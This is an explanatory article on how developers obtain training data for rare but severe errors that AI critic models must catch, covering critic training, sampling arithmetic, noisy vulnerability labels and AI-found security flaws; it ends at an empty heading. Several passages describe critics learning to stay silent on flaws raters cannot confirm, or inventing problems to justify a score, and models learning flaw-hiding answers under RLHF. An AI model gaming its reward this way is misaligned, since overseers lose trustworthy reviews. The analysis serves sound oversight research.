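# Obtaining training data for rare but severe errors in critic models

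## What critic models do and which errors they must not miss

A critic model is an AI model that takes a task and an answer and reports the errors in the answer as text, a score or both. The answer usually comes from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the critic is usually one too. Developers build critics because language models now produce more code, advice and research text than people can read carefully. Critics learn from examples, but the most damaging errors may be so rare in ordinary output that a training set contains hardly any of them. Researchers have tried several ways of finding or making more examples of these errors. It is partly unclear whether a critic trained on manufactured errors also finds the errors that models make on their own.

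### Input, output and uses

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, defined the critic's task in a simple form that later work kept. The critic takes a question (Q) and an answer (A) and writes a critique (C), or Q, A → C. They also defined the task of judging whether a critique is valid and helpful, or Q, A, C → yes or no. In one of their examples, the question asks for a story's setting, the answer describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique objects that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

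Some critics also grade the work they review. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained to list the problems it finds in a mathematical proof and then grade the proof. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw.

Critic models were originally meant to help human raters find flaws in other models' answers. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of several answers and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. If the raters overlook a flaw, the model learns to write answers that look good but contain it. Saunders and colleagues found that people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. OpenAI later built CriticGPT,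 a critic for code, for the same purpose.

A critic can also replace the rater and supply the training reward. Shao and colleagues used their critic's grade as the reward for the model that writes the proofs, so the reward does not penalize errors that the critic misses.

Companies also run critics on finished work before anyone relies on it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Anthropic launched a comparable product in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to its documentation, *Code Review*, several AI agents each look for a different class of problem, a further step checks their findings to remove false alarms, and the reviewer tags each remaining finding by severity. People decide whether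 to merge the change.

These uses call for different critics. Trębacz and colleagues accept a reward-giving critic that complains too much, because in training they want to catch as many mistakes as possible. A reviewer that developers see every day must keep false alarms down, or they will stop using it. They weigh what a finding is likely to save against what it is likely to cost. If $p$ is the probability that the finding is true, $S$ the damage it would prevent, $V$ the cost of having a person check it and $F$ the further cost of a false alarm, the quantity they want to be as large as possible is

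$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Suppose that checking a finding costs 1 unit and a false alarm costs 2 more. For an ordinary bug that would cost 7 units if missed, the expression is positive when the critic's probability that the bug is real exceeds one-third. For a bug that would cost 1,000 units, the threshold is about 0.3%. From here on, a "severe" error is one that, if missed, does far more harm than a false alarm.

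Nobody will read some three hundred false alarms for each true one, so a critic can't report every faint suspicion of disaster, even though under the formula that would seem best. It has to be good at recognising severe errors, and it needs examples to learn how.

### How a critic learns

The usual training loop adapts RLHF to critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran it in these steps:

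1. The developers take a set of questions with answers and sample several critiques of each answer from the current critic.
2. People rate the critiques.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the ratings.
4. They optimise the critic against the reward model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here PPO, proximal policy optimisation), which makes critiques with a high predicted rating more likely.

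Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was and how good it was overall. Raters who knew of a particular bug in the code also recorded whether the critique had pointed it out. The reward model learned to predict the score for overall quality, so a missed severe error lowers the critic's reward only if the rater notices it and lowers that score because of it.

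When an AI agent works on a task with a checkable outcome, the critic can be rewarded more directly, without a person judging the critique. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) proposes inserting the critique partway through the work, letting the agent continue from that point several times, and using the average final reward of those continuations as the critic's reward.

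### Why open-ended tasks are hard

That shortcut requires a way to distinguish success from failure without relying on the critic, such as a test suite for a program or an answer key for an exam question. Treatment plans, literature reviews and proofs in ordinary prose have no such check.

Without a reference flaw, meaning a flaw known in advance, a rater has to judge whether a critique is both correct and complete. Checking correctness is laborious but limited, since the rater can take the claims one at a time, and Saunders and colleagues point out that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Checking completeness is much harder, because the rater must know everything important that is wrong with the answer, which is the knowledge the critic was supposed to provide. McAleese and colleagues note that raters may struggle both to validate obscure claims and to spot important issues that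 no critique mentioned. Their raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better on ordinary low-rated answers, but agreed considerably more when they had a reference flaw to check the critiques against.

Shao and colleagues had mathematicians give each proof a score $s$ and rewarded the critic by $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the critic's own score. A critic could thus give a bad proof the correct low score, justify it with defects that did not exist, and still receive the full reward. They added a second model to check whether the listed problems are real and whether they justify the score. As judged by this second model, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. This check addresses invented problems, but a missed problem still lowers the critic's reward only through the overall score, which doesn't show what the critic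 missed.

Other recent work narrows the task. *ReCrit* (2026) trains critics on science questions with fixed answers and leaves open-ended tasks for later, arguing that they need stronger judges. *RLAC* (2025) covers free-form text, where checking every possible requirement would be impractical. Its critic names one requirement that the text probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does. A confirmed violation is a usable training signal, but it doesn't show whether the text contains a worse error.

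### Three errors to keep in mind

The first example, shown in full in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), is a file-access check that an attacker can bypass. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its absolute form and then tests whether it starts with "/safedir". An attacker can therefore open "/safedir_backup/keys.txt", which starts with the same characters, or use a symbolic link, a file inside the permitted directory that points to one outside it. The error is easy to miss because the function does refuse when a tester asks for a system file or tries to climb out of the directory with "..".

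CriticGPT identified both routes. It suggested using commonpath, a function that compares whole directory names, but this alone closes only the first route because the absolute path can still contain unresolved symbolic links. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious the problems in its other comments on the same code were.

Real software has had this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes it in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Earlier versions of the server could expose files they weren't meant to if the files' paths began like that of a permitted directory. A companion entry, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), covers unintended file access through symbolic links. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the matching-path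 flaw 7.3 out of 10, or "high", in its *CVE-2025-53110* (2025).

The second example is a wrong drug dose in otherwise fluent medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice from AI systems on cases drawn from real consultations between doctors, and wrote the possible actions as orders, such as prednisone 20 mg daily for 5 days. An extra zero would change that dose to 200 mg, but the sentence would still be grammatical, the drug might still be the right one, and the explanation could be faultless. Whether a patient would survive a tenfold error depends on the drug and the patient, so the critic needs medical knowledge as well as attention to detail.

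The third example is a citation that does not exist or does not support the claim. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in health information for patients, language models cite articles and books that nobody wrote and attribute content to the wrong reference. A search in a library catalogue will often expose an invented source, but someone has to read a real source to find out that it does not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore separates the question of whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim, and notes earlier tests in which sources with valid links did not always support the answer.

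### Severity is separate from frequency

How bad an error is and how often it occurs are independent of each other, which gives four combinations:

| | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | An unclear variable name in code | A misspelt author's name in a correct citation |
| **Severe** | Medical advice, from a weak model, that leaves out a necessary test | A bypassable file-access check; a tenfold dose; an invented trial cited in support of a treatment |

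The placements are illustrative and depend on the setting. An invented citation in casual conversation may be harmless, and some models invent sources often.

Severe errors are sometimes common. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Severity is itself hard to judge, and they counted an error as severe only when three physicians all rated it so. At these rates, an ordinary sample contains many severe errors, but a particular kind, such as a tenfold dosing error, can still be very rare. Wu and colleagues write that the usual practice of having experts review a sample of answers cannot systematically detect the rare but severe failures that matter most for safety.

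Judging a critic's performance requires three measures. Recall is the share of errors that the critic reports. Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are correct. The base rate is the share of answers checked in real use that contain the error.

Good averages on the first two can hide a complete failure on severe errors. Take an invented set of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, of which 196 are minor and 4 severe, and two critics:

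| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors found, of 196 | 180 | 160 |
| Severe errors found, of 4 | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms | 20 | 36 |
| Recall, all errors | 90% | 82% |
| Precision | 90% | 82% |
| Recall, severe errors | 0% | 100% |

Critic A scores higher on both overall measures but missed every severe error. If a missed minor error does 1 unit of harm and a missed severe error does 500, critic A lets through 2,016 units of harm and critic B lets through 36.

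Published figures for critics in use can leave out the errors that the critics miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is evidence of high precision, but it doesn't measure the bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn users of OpenAI's reviewer not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

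One remedy is to weight errors by severity, as Wu and colleagues do when they score medical advice. With the weights above, critic A's recall falls from 90% to about 8%, while critic B's rises to 98%. This fixes the measurement, provided that the test set contains severe errors. Training has the same problem, because a reward averaged over these 200 errors rewards the critic far more for improving on the other 196 than for learning to detect the 4 severe ones, which pushes it towards critic A. McAleese and colleagues observed something similar when their critic learned to leave out many types of error that were less common among the bugs it had trained on. Weights can correct the balance, but the critic still has only four severe errors to learn from, and random sampling is a slow way to get more.

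Developers have several other ways to train a critic on rare errors. They can collect natural errors, which people or models make without anyone trying to cause them, from logs, code histories and incident records. They can also plant flaws by having a person, program or model deliberately put errors into otherwise acceptable answers. Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model fail, and the errors the model then makes are called elicited errors. In adversarial generation, a generator produces flawed answers and earns a reward when the critic misses them. Upweighting makes existing rare cases count for more in training by repeating them or multiplying their loss or reward. Planted, elicited and generated errors may all differ from the errors a critic meets in use, so their value depends on transfer, which is how well a critic trained on them finds natural errors.

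## Why random samples contain too few severe errors

The simplest way to get training data for a critic is to draw answers at random from a model's ordinary output and pay people to mark the errors. This often fails for severe errors because the sample contains few of them and the reviewers overlook some of those.

### Expected counts

Let $p$ now stand for the error rate, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn answer contains a given severe error. (In the earlier cost formula, $p$ was the probability that a finding is true.) A sample of $n$ independent answers contains $np$ such errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is

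$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If one answer in 10,000 contains the error, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no examples. A sample of 10,000 contains one on average, but still has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one example.

The same expression gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no examples of the error. Suppose reviewers who never miss this error find none in $n$ answers. The highest error rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and because $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the limit is about $3/n$. If reviewers find no such errors in 10,000 answers, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million.

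These formulas assume that errors occur independently, but real errors often cluster. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, found 30 invented references in 14 papers, seven of them in one paper. A sample that includes that paper gains seven examples, but they share a topic, authors, and probably the tool that produced them. A critic would learn less from them than from seven unrelated cases.

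### What the labels cost

Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice a share $r$ of the severe errors in front of them, $n$ answers yield $npr$ noticed errors on average, so finding $k$ of them takes about

$$n = \frac{k}{pr}$$

answers. Suppose that a developer wants 500 examples of an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and that reviewers notice half of them. The developer then has to have $500 / (0.0001 \times 0.5)$, or 10 million, answers reviewed.

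Careful review is slow. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues paid to write critiques of code took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. At that speed, and with 2,000 working hours in a year, the 500 examples would cost:

| Error rate | Answers to review | Reviewer hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 83,000 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 830,000 | 420 |
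| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 8.3 million | 4,200 |

The hours are rough because the 50 minutes is a median rather than an average and includes writing a full critique. A quick verdict of "good" or "bad" takes less time, but a hurried reviewer notices less. If each review takes time $t$, finding one error takes $t/(pr)$ on average, so halving $t$ reduces this time only if reviewers still notice more than half as many errors per review as before.

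Even when reviewers work slowly, $r$ is well below 1. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors had planted bugs in the code, and the reviewers still caught far fewer of them than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and less to the fact that they didn't know some software libraries well and that some bugs were difficult.

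### Severe errors labelled as good answers

Researchers who forecast market crashes and natural disasters also have too few examples. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reviews methods for generating artificial ones. A crash is obvious once it has happened, but a severe error in an answer may go unnoticed, in which case it enters the training data with the wrong label.

In the example above, the 10 million answers contain 1,000 severe errors. Reviewers notice 500 and label the other 500 good. The missed errors are only about 1 in 20,000 of the answers labelled good, so a spot check of those labels would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But they are half of the examples of this error that the critic will see.

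The simplest kind of critic learns to predict the label. For answers that contain the error, suppose that the critic gives the label "bad" a probability $q$. Under the standard training loss, its average penalty on these answers is

$$-\left[r\log q + (1-r)\log(1-q)\right]$$

which is smallest when $q = r$. So even a critic that could recognise the error perfectly would learn to report the reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers notice this kind of error one time in ten, the critic learns to call such an answer 10% likely to be bad, and it stays silent if it reports only what it thinks more likely than not. A lower threshold for reporting would recover some of these cases. It would also let through the critic's other 10% suspicions, many of them about sound answers.

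Critics that learn from ratings of their critiques have a related problem. Suppose a report earns 1 point if the rater accepts it and loses 2 if the rater rejects it as a fake problem, while silence earns 0. If the rater recognises a true report with probability $a$, reporting the error earns $a - 2(1-a)$ on average, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds two-thirds. The critic therefore scores higher by saying nothing about an obscure flaw that the rater can't confirm. This problem is probably milder than the first, because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it unaided, so $a$ should usually be higher than $r$.

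McAleese and colleagues found some direct evidence of such labels in real training data. They ran their critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person re-examined the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The 24% applies only to the answers the critic flagged, not to all the "flawless" data, and a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a severe error.

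Invented citations get past reviewers too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, after three to five reviewers had read each paper. Its data come from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software. Peer reviewers don't usually check every reference, so these findings are weak evidence of how well people could find such errors if asked. But a developer who used published papers as examples of good citation practice would teach the critic to accept invented citations.

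### How often the three errors occur

Published figures for vulnerabilities in model-written code vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. The highest come from tests built around known dangers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three programming tasks, whose instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Six leading coding agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. On tasks involving path and file weaknesses, like the one in the "/safedir" example, the pooled figure was 24.3%.

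Each of these tasks contains a trap, and the selection favoured hard cases, so the results don't measure the error rate in ordinary code. They also depend on the prompt. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 24.7% to 46.2%.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines applications in public use whose makers described what they wanted to an AI agent and let it write the code. Of these applications, 91.0% had at least one vulnerability, and about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were rated critical or high severity.

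Code that developers have chosen to keep in their projects looks much safer. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GitHub code that developers had credited to an AI tool in comments, most often ChatGPT, with older, probably human-written code from the same projects. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known patterns of weakness, raised 0.514 high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines of the AI-written code and 0.52 per 1,000 lines of the older code. An alert may be a false alarm, and CodeQL misses flaws that match none of its patterns.

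Much of the apparent conflict between the last two results could arise because they count flaws in different units. At 0.514 alerts per 1,000 lines, a 20-line function would raise an alert about 1% of the time, whereas a 10,000-line application would raise about five alerts. At the same density, a critic that reads single functions would therefore rarely encounter a flaw, while one that reads whole applications would almost always encounter one. The error rate in the formulas has to be the rate for whatever the critic reads at one time.

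Severe errors as a whole are not scarce in medical advice, but a specific one, such as a tenfold overdose, could be. The NOHARM figures given earlier allow a rough estimate of how rare, though they come from consultations between doctors, not from patients' questions to chatbots. The safest model's rate of potential severe harm was 2.9%. If omissions made up 80% of that, as they did across the study, active mistakes of every kind would affect fewer than 0.6% of its cases. If one in fifty of those mistakes was a tenfold overdose, that error would occur about once in 8,600 cases, close to the 1 in 10,000 assumed above.

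Studies of citations cover the widest range of settings. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tests the academic references given by ten models, most of them small and none with access to search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checks the links given by models that can search the web, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Zhao and colleagues studied 2.5 million finished papers, which may have been written with any model or none. They calculated how far the share of references that they couldn't match to a real title had risen above its level before ChatGPT. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*,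 which covered biomedical papers.

| Setting | What counts as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Models without search (Naser) | No adequate match in three scholarly databases | 11.4% to 56.8% of references |
| Models with search (Rao and colleagues) | Dead link with no archived copy | 4.8% of links |
| Deep research agents (Rao and colleagues) | Dead link with no archived copy | 10.7% of links |
| Finished papers, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | Unmatched titles in excess of the earlier level | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |
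| Biomedical papers, early 2026 (Badalova and Mayr) | Identifier doesn't fit the reference and no database has the title | At least one in 1 of 277 papers |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because in the second and third, for instance, a real web page counts as invented if nobody archived it. It is also uncertain whether search causes the lower rate. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found between 14% and 95% of their citations invalid, but reports no consistent effect from turning on online search. Checking the links afterwards seems to help. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of invented links in the final answers fell below 2%.

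The measured error rate can depend as much on the counting method as on the setting. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 invented references among roughly 97 million that it could check, or about 1 in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.27%, or about 1 in 370, for a sample from the same archive of biomedical papers. The gap is partly because the audit goes back to January 2023, when invented references were much rarer. The audit also counts only references that failed several checks, while Zhao and colleagues estimate a total without deciding which references are invented. Only the audit's method therefore produces labelled examples for training a critic.

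### Where errors are common but examples are still short

Some severe errors are common enough to sample, including insecure code on difficult tasks, omissions in medical advice and citation errors from models without search. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, six agents made a total of 2,700 attempts, and the published rates imply that at least 1,300 produced code that worked but was vulnerable. A developer could generate any amount of flawed code by running agents on similar tasks.

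Reliable ways to tell which code is flawed are scarce here. Five security experts had to write new tests for the benchmark's public vulnerabilities because the existing ones were often unreliable. A program could pass some of them just by including the right comment. Some weaknesses are also harder to label than others. A reader can often see from the code alone that it writes past the end of a block of memory, but has to know who may see the data to recognize that a response reveals too much. Only 0.7% of the agents' attempts involving this second kind of weakness were both working and secure, so examples of the error are plentiful, but reliable labels for them are hard to obtain.

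Labels for citations are also scarce, even though a reference either exists or doesn't. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), automatic checks left 36% to 61% of citations unresolved in nearly all the conditions tested. Of 35 unresolved citations checked by hand, 16 were invented, 4 were real, and 15 remained unclear. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checks of 464 suspicious references confirmed 30, about one in fifteen. Automatic tools are not accurate enough to replace this work. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The tool that caught the most faulty references, 32, also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, and the one with the fewest false alarms missed 15 faulty ones.

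A dataset can have plenty of errors and labels but little variety. The 1,300 vulnerable solutions all come from the same 150 vulnerabilities, so many of them contain the same flaw. Random samples of ordinary output also lack variety, because a few common kinds of error dominate them. For example, a model might have an error rate of 1%, with 0.9 percentage points coming from one familiar mistake and 0.1 from a hundred equally rare ones. A sample of 10,000 answers would contain about 100 errors. Around 90 would be the familiar mistake, and the other 10 would cover only nine or ten of the hundred rare kinds. The critic would have no examples of the other ninety or so, and doubling the sample would still leave out about eighty.

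### Why better models make the problem worse

Developers train models to avoid the errors they know about, and they know most about errors that are frequent and easy to see, so those should disappear first. The remaining errors are individually rarer and harder to notice, so $p$ and $r$ both fall.

Suppose two severe errors each occur once in 1,000 answers, and reviewers notice the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Reviewers would need to read about 500,000 answers to find 500 severe errors in total. If training then removes nine-tenths of the first error and leaves the second untouched, the model makes 45% fewer severe errors, but reviewers need to read about 2.6 million answers to find 500, about five times as many. They also notice only about 17% of the severe errors in the sample, down from 50%, and the rest go into the training data as good answers.

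Newer models don't always follow this tendency. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%, compared with 48.8% for Haiku 3.5. More capable models can even preserve existing errors. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, security experts examined failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5, which had the best overall result, was also the agent that most often reproduced existing code word for word, including the vulnerability.

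An error that is rare per answer can still occur many times in total. OpenAI's code reviewer is reported to handle more than 100,000 pull requests a day. At that volume, a severe flaw that occurs in one of every 10,000 would appear in about ten a day, or more than 3,600 a year. A random sample of a thousand pull requests would probably contain none of these, and nobody could tell from the records which pull requests had the flaw unless someone later found it, for instance because the software failed or an attacker exploited it.

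## Collecting real cases from logs, code histories and incident records

People sometimes discover a flaw after the work is already in use, and the discovery often leaves a record, such as a code change that fixes the flaw, a court order about an invented citation or a complaint about a chatbot's advice. Developers can search these records for natural errors instead of sampling answers at random.

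### From records to training cases

The work has six steps:

1. Choose a source where the error is likely to have left a trace.
2. Filter it cheaply. For the "/safedir" flaw, this could be a keyword search for "path traversal", the usual name for attacks that escape a permitted directory. For dosing errors, it could be a rule that keeps every answer containing a dose.
3. Have an existing critic score what remains, and put the most suspicious records first.
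4. Ask experts to check the top of the list and write down what each error is.
5. Remove duplicates and near-copies.
6. Divide the cases into training and test sets by project, author or date, so that the test cases are new to the critic.

The filter and the ranking save reviewers most of the reading. Suppose that 100 of a million answers contain the error, and that these two steps put 50 of those 100 among the top 10,000. Reviewers who read the top 10,000 and notice half of the errors they see would find 25, or one for every 400 answers. With random sampling, they would find one for every 20,000. McAleese and colleagues' re-review of "flawless" answers used the same principle.

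Duplicates shared between the training and test sets make a critic look better than it is. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, built a dataset of 503,332 functions from public vulnerability records. When they split its C and C++ functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had a near-copy in the training set, often their own repaired version. Keeping all functions from the same code change in the same set lowered this to 16%. They eliminated the overlap by grouping functions that share at least 80% of their five-token sequences and dropping any test function whose group also appeared in the training set.

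They also sorted the cases by date, so that a critic never trains on flaws discovered after those in its test. In a separate test, they held out whole projects. This matters because 75.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions came from the Linux kernel, so a critic could do well on a random test set just by learning patterns specific to the kernel's code.

### Bug fixes and vulnerability databases

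Most collections of real security flaws start from CVE records, which are public catalogue entries that identify known vulnerabilities. Some records link to the commit (a saved change to a project's code) that repaired the flaw. Of the 404,454 records that Ouchebara and Dupont downloaded, 30,773 had a usable link. The standard method is to label every function the commit changed as vulnerable before the change and safe after it. This gives developers flawed code, a repaired version, and a description of the flaw that they can judge critiques against.

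The "vulnerable" label means only that someone changed the function while fixing a vulnerability. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a fix to zstd, a compression library, that changed four functions. One change added the missing size check, and the other three only added debugging messages. BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four functions as vulnerable.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, measured how often functions labeled "vulnerable" are mislabeled. Three people examined 50 such functions from each of several datasets, and the team took figures for four other datasets from an earlier audit. In their own dataset, PrimeVul, they label a function vulnerable only if it is the only one changed by the commit that fixed the vulnerability, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it.

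| Dataset | Basis of the label | Correct "vulnerable" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | People picked the commits; every changed function counts | 24% |
| BigVul | Every function changed by a fix | 25% |
| CrossVul | Every function changed by a fix | 48% |
| CVEfixes | Every function changed by a fix | 52% |
| DiverseVul | Every function changed by a fix | 60% |
| PrimeVul | Only function changed by the fix | 86% |
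| PrimeVul | Description points to the function | 92% |
| SVEN | Experts checked each function | 94% |

The last three figures correspond to 43, 46 and 47 correct labels out of 50. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the results do show that a simple rule can come close to expert checking. The methods also leave fewer examples. PrimeVul drew on four earlier datasets and kept 6,968 vulnerable functions, whereas DiverseVul alone has 18,945. Ouchebara and Dupont prefer to keep doubtful cases and give each a confidence grade, though they haven't yet checked the grades by hand.

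Zhang and Chen used an AI agent to test all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by running the code. For each function, the agent rebuilt the historical software, attacked the function, and repeated the attack on the repaired version. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0%, could not settle 22.3%, and obtained no usable result for the remaining 1.5%. Two experts who could not see the agent's decisions agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations and 92% of the rejections they sampled. When the researchers retrained five vulnerability detectors on the corrected labels, four improved on each of the two datasets they tried.

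Even careful reviewers disagree about these labels, partly because they can use different criteria. Two earlier teams checked the same 70 BigVul functions and agreed on 77% of them. Zhang and Chen's agent confirmed a label if the function had any real defect, while a human auditor might reject the label because the defect in the CVE record was elsewhere.

Correctly labelled examples can still be poor training data. One of those teams found 39 truly vulnerable functions in its BigVul sample and 65 in its DiverseVul sample, and judged that none could be recognised as vulnerable from the function alone, because the evidence was in other parts of the program. A critic trained on such functions in isolation has to guess, and may learn to report flaws it has no grounds for. The fix also may not show where the error was. Ouchebara and Dupont found that 32.6% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions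 had fixes that only added code, such as a missing check, so there was no faulty line to point to. They link the added code to the existing statement it protects, which gives a critic something to locate.

The "safe" labels can be wrong, because an unchanged function is only presumed safe. Zhang and Chen found that about 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in the three datasets were also labelled safe elsewhere in them.

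AI code reviewers such as OpenAI's read changes, so their developers would want the commit that introduced a flaw, but tracing it is unreliable. *VulContextBench* (2026) describes an audit that kept only 111 of 307 candidates. The most common reason for rejection was that the label pointed to whichever commit had last edited the line. For ordinary bugs, *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that a manual study of more than 7,000 issue reports found many filed as bugs that actually requested features or tidying, and that many genuine fixes have no link to a report.

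Some CVE records describe flaws that do not exist. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 records from one code repository and found that 54 were AI fabrications. These fabricated records had still reached the US national vulnerability database.

### Security flaws found by frontier models

The number of published vulnerabilities has risen sharply since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find them on its own. The 2026 count passed 100,000 on 13 November (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). A researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, attributes most of the current volume to AI-assisted searching. Some of the rise comes from cataloguers adding old flaws (Help Net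 Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

The clearest figures on confirmed cases come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94%, to be real. In about a year, one company's models found nearly as many confirmed flaws as PrimeVul has vulnerable functions, though a flaw and a function aren't quite the same unit. The 94% rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, which covers an earlier batch, cites the security company Echo's warning that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample.

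Confirmed severe flaws are scarcer than these totals suggest. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them real but only 62.4% high or critical. Among 27 published flaws that Help Net Security discusses, the model's severity rating differed from the independent one for 14 and was too high for 13. One of those 13 required the attacker to already have a privileged internal credential. Such requirements are hard to infer from source code, so a critic's developers can't take severity labels from the model that found the flaw.

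Confirmed security flaws are therefore becoming less scarce, mainly for companies that have a strong model and people to check its findings. Outsiders get far fewer of them. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, and maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 findings it had reported to them. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update in July.

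Expert time is now the main limit. Stenberg (2026), who leads the data-transfer tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report to curl takes hours to days to assess, and that AI tools are good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding whether they matter for security. Duplicate reports take up more of this time. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linux creator Linus Torvalds complains that different people are finding the same flaws with the same tools. Google has stopped taking submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

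These flaws also don't always match what a critic needs to learn. Many of the published flaws are memory errors in long-established C and C++ projects, which are of limited use for training a critic to review new web applications. Training Mythos on a flaw it found unaided would probably improve it little, although the same flaw could help to train a smaller and cheaper critic.

### Records of invented citations

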